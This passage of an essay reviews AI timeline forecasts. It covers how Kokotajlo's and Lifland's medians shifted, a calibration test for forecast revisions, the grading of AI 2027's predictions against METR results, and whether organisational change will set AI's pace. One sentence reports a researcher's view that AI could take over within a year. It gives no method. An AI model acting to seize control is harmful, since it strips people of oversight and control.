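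Lifland's older forecasts look less like ideal learning. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone the same way one time in 16. The pattern suggests that he adjusted too little each time, and he wrote in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks. But the pattern is weak evidence, because a single long surprise, such as the rapid improvement of language models, could produce the same sequence.

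Since early 2025 both men's dates have moved later and then earlier again. Mixed evidence should produce some reversals, but too many large ones are a sign of overreaction. If a forecaster uses evidence well, the squared changes in a probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. Suppose someone's probability of AGI before 2028 went from 50 per cent to 20 and back to 50. The squared changes add up to 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, but p(1 − p) has not fallen, because it is 0.25 at both the start and the end. One such record proves little, since the rule holds only on average, but a forecaster who produced many like it would be reacting to noise.

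The forecasters now disagree less. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI were three years apart in April 2025 and four years apart in January 2026, but by November the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Individual forecasts have also narrowed. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, a period of more than two years, whereas in November the group put more than half of the probability within about 14 months. Narrower ranges show learning only if they turn out to be right, and the model had given less than 4 per cent to an outcome that occurred, which suggests that the earlier ranges were already too narrow.

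Comparing specific predictions with results is a better test of a forecast than tracking changes in its median. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. But the speed-up in AI research they infer from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario. AI had improved more slowly than they predicted while apparently contributing more to research, so their model's link between AI capability and research speed needs revising.

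Other forecasters have also revised their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within a year. Many of these revisions were made in response to the same METR report, so they add little independent evidence.

### The pace of people and organisations

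In their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change, rather than capability alone, will set the pace of AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

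METR's November results support them on that gap. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of them useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. This difficulty matters for the AI Futures Project's dates because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to make such decisions well.

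The argument about organisations applies more to dates defined by economic growth than to dates defined by AI capabilities. Hospitals, schools and governments may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, which would delay its effect on growth. An AI company can adopt its own systems much faster, as Anthropic's rapid automation of its own research shows. A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 even if most of the economy changed slowly, so slow adoption elsewhere would not show that the forecast had failed.
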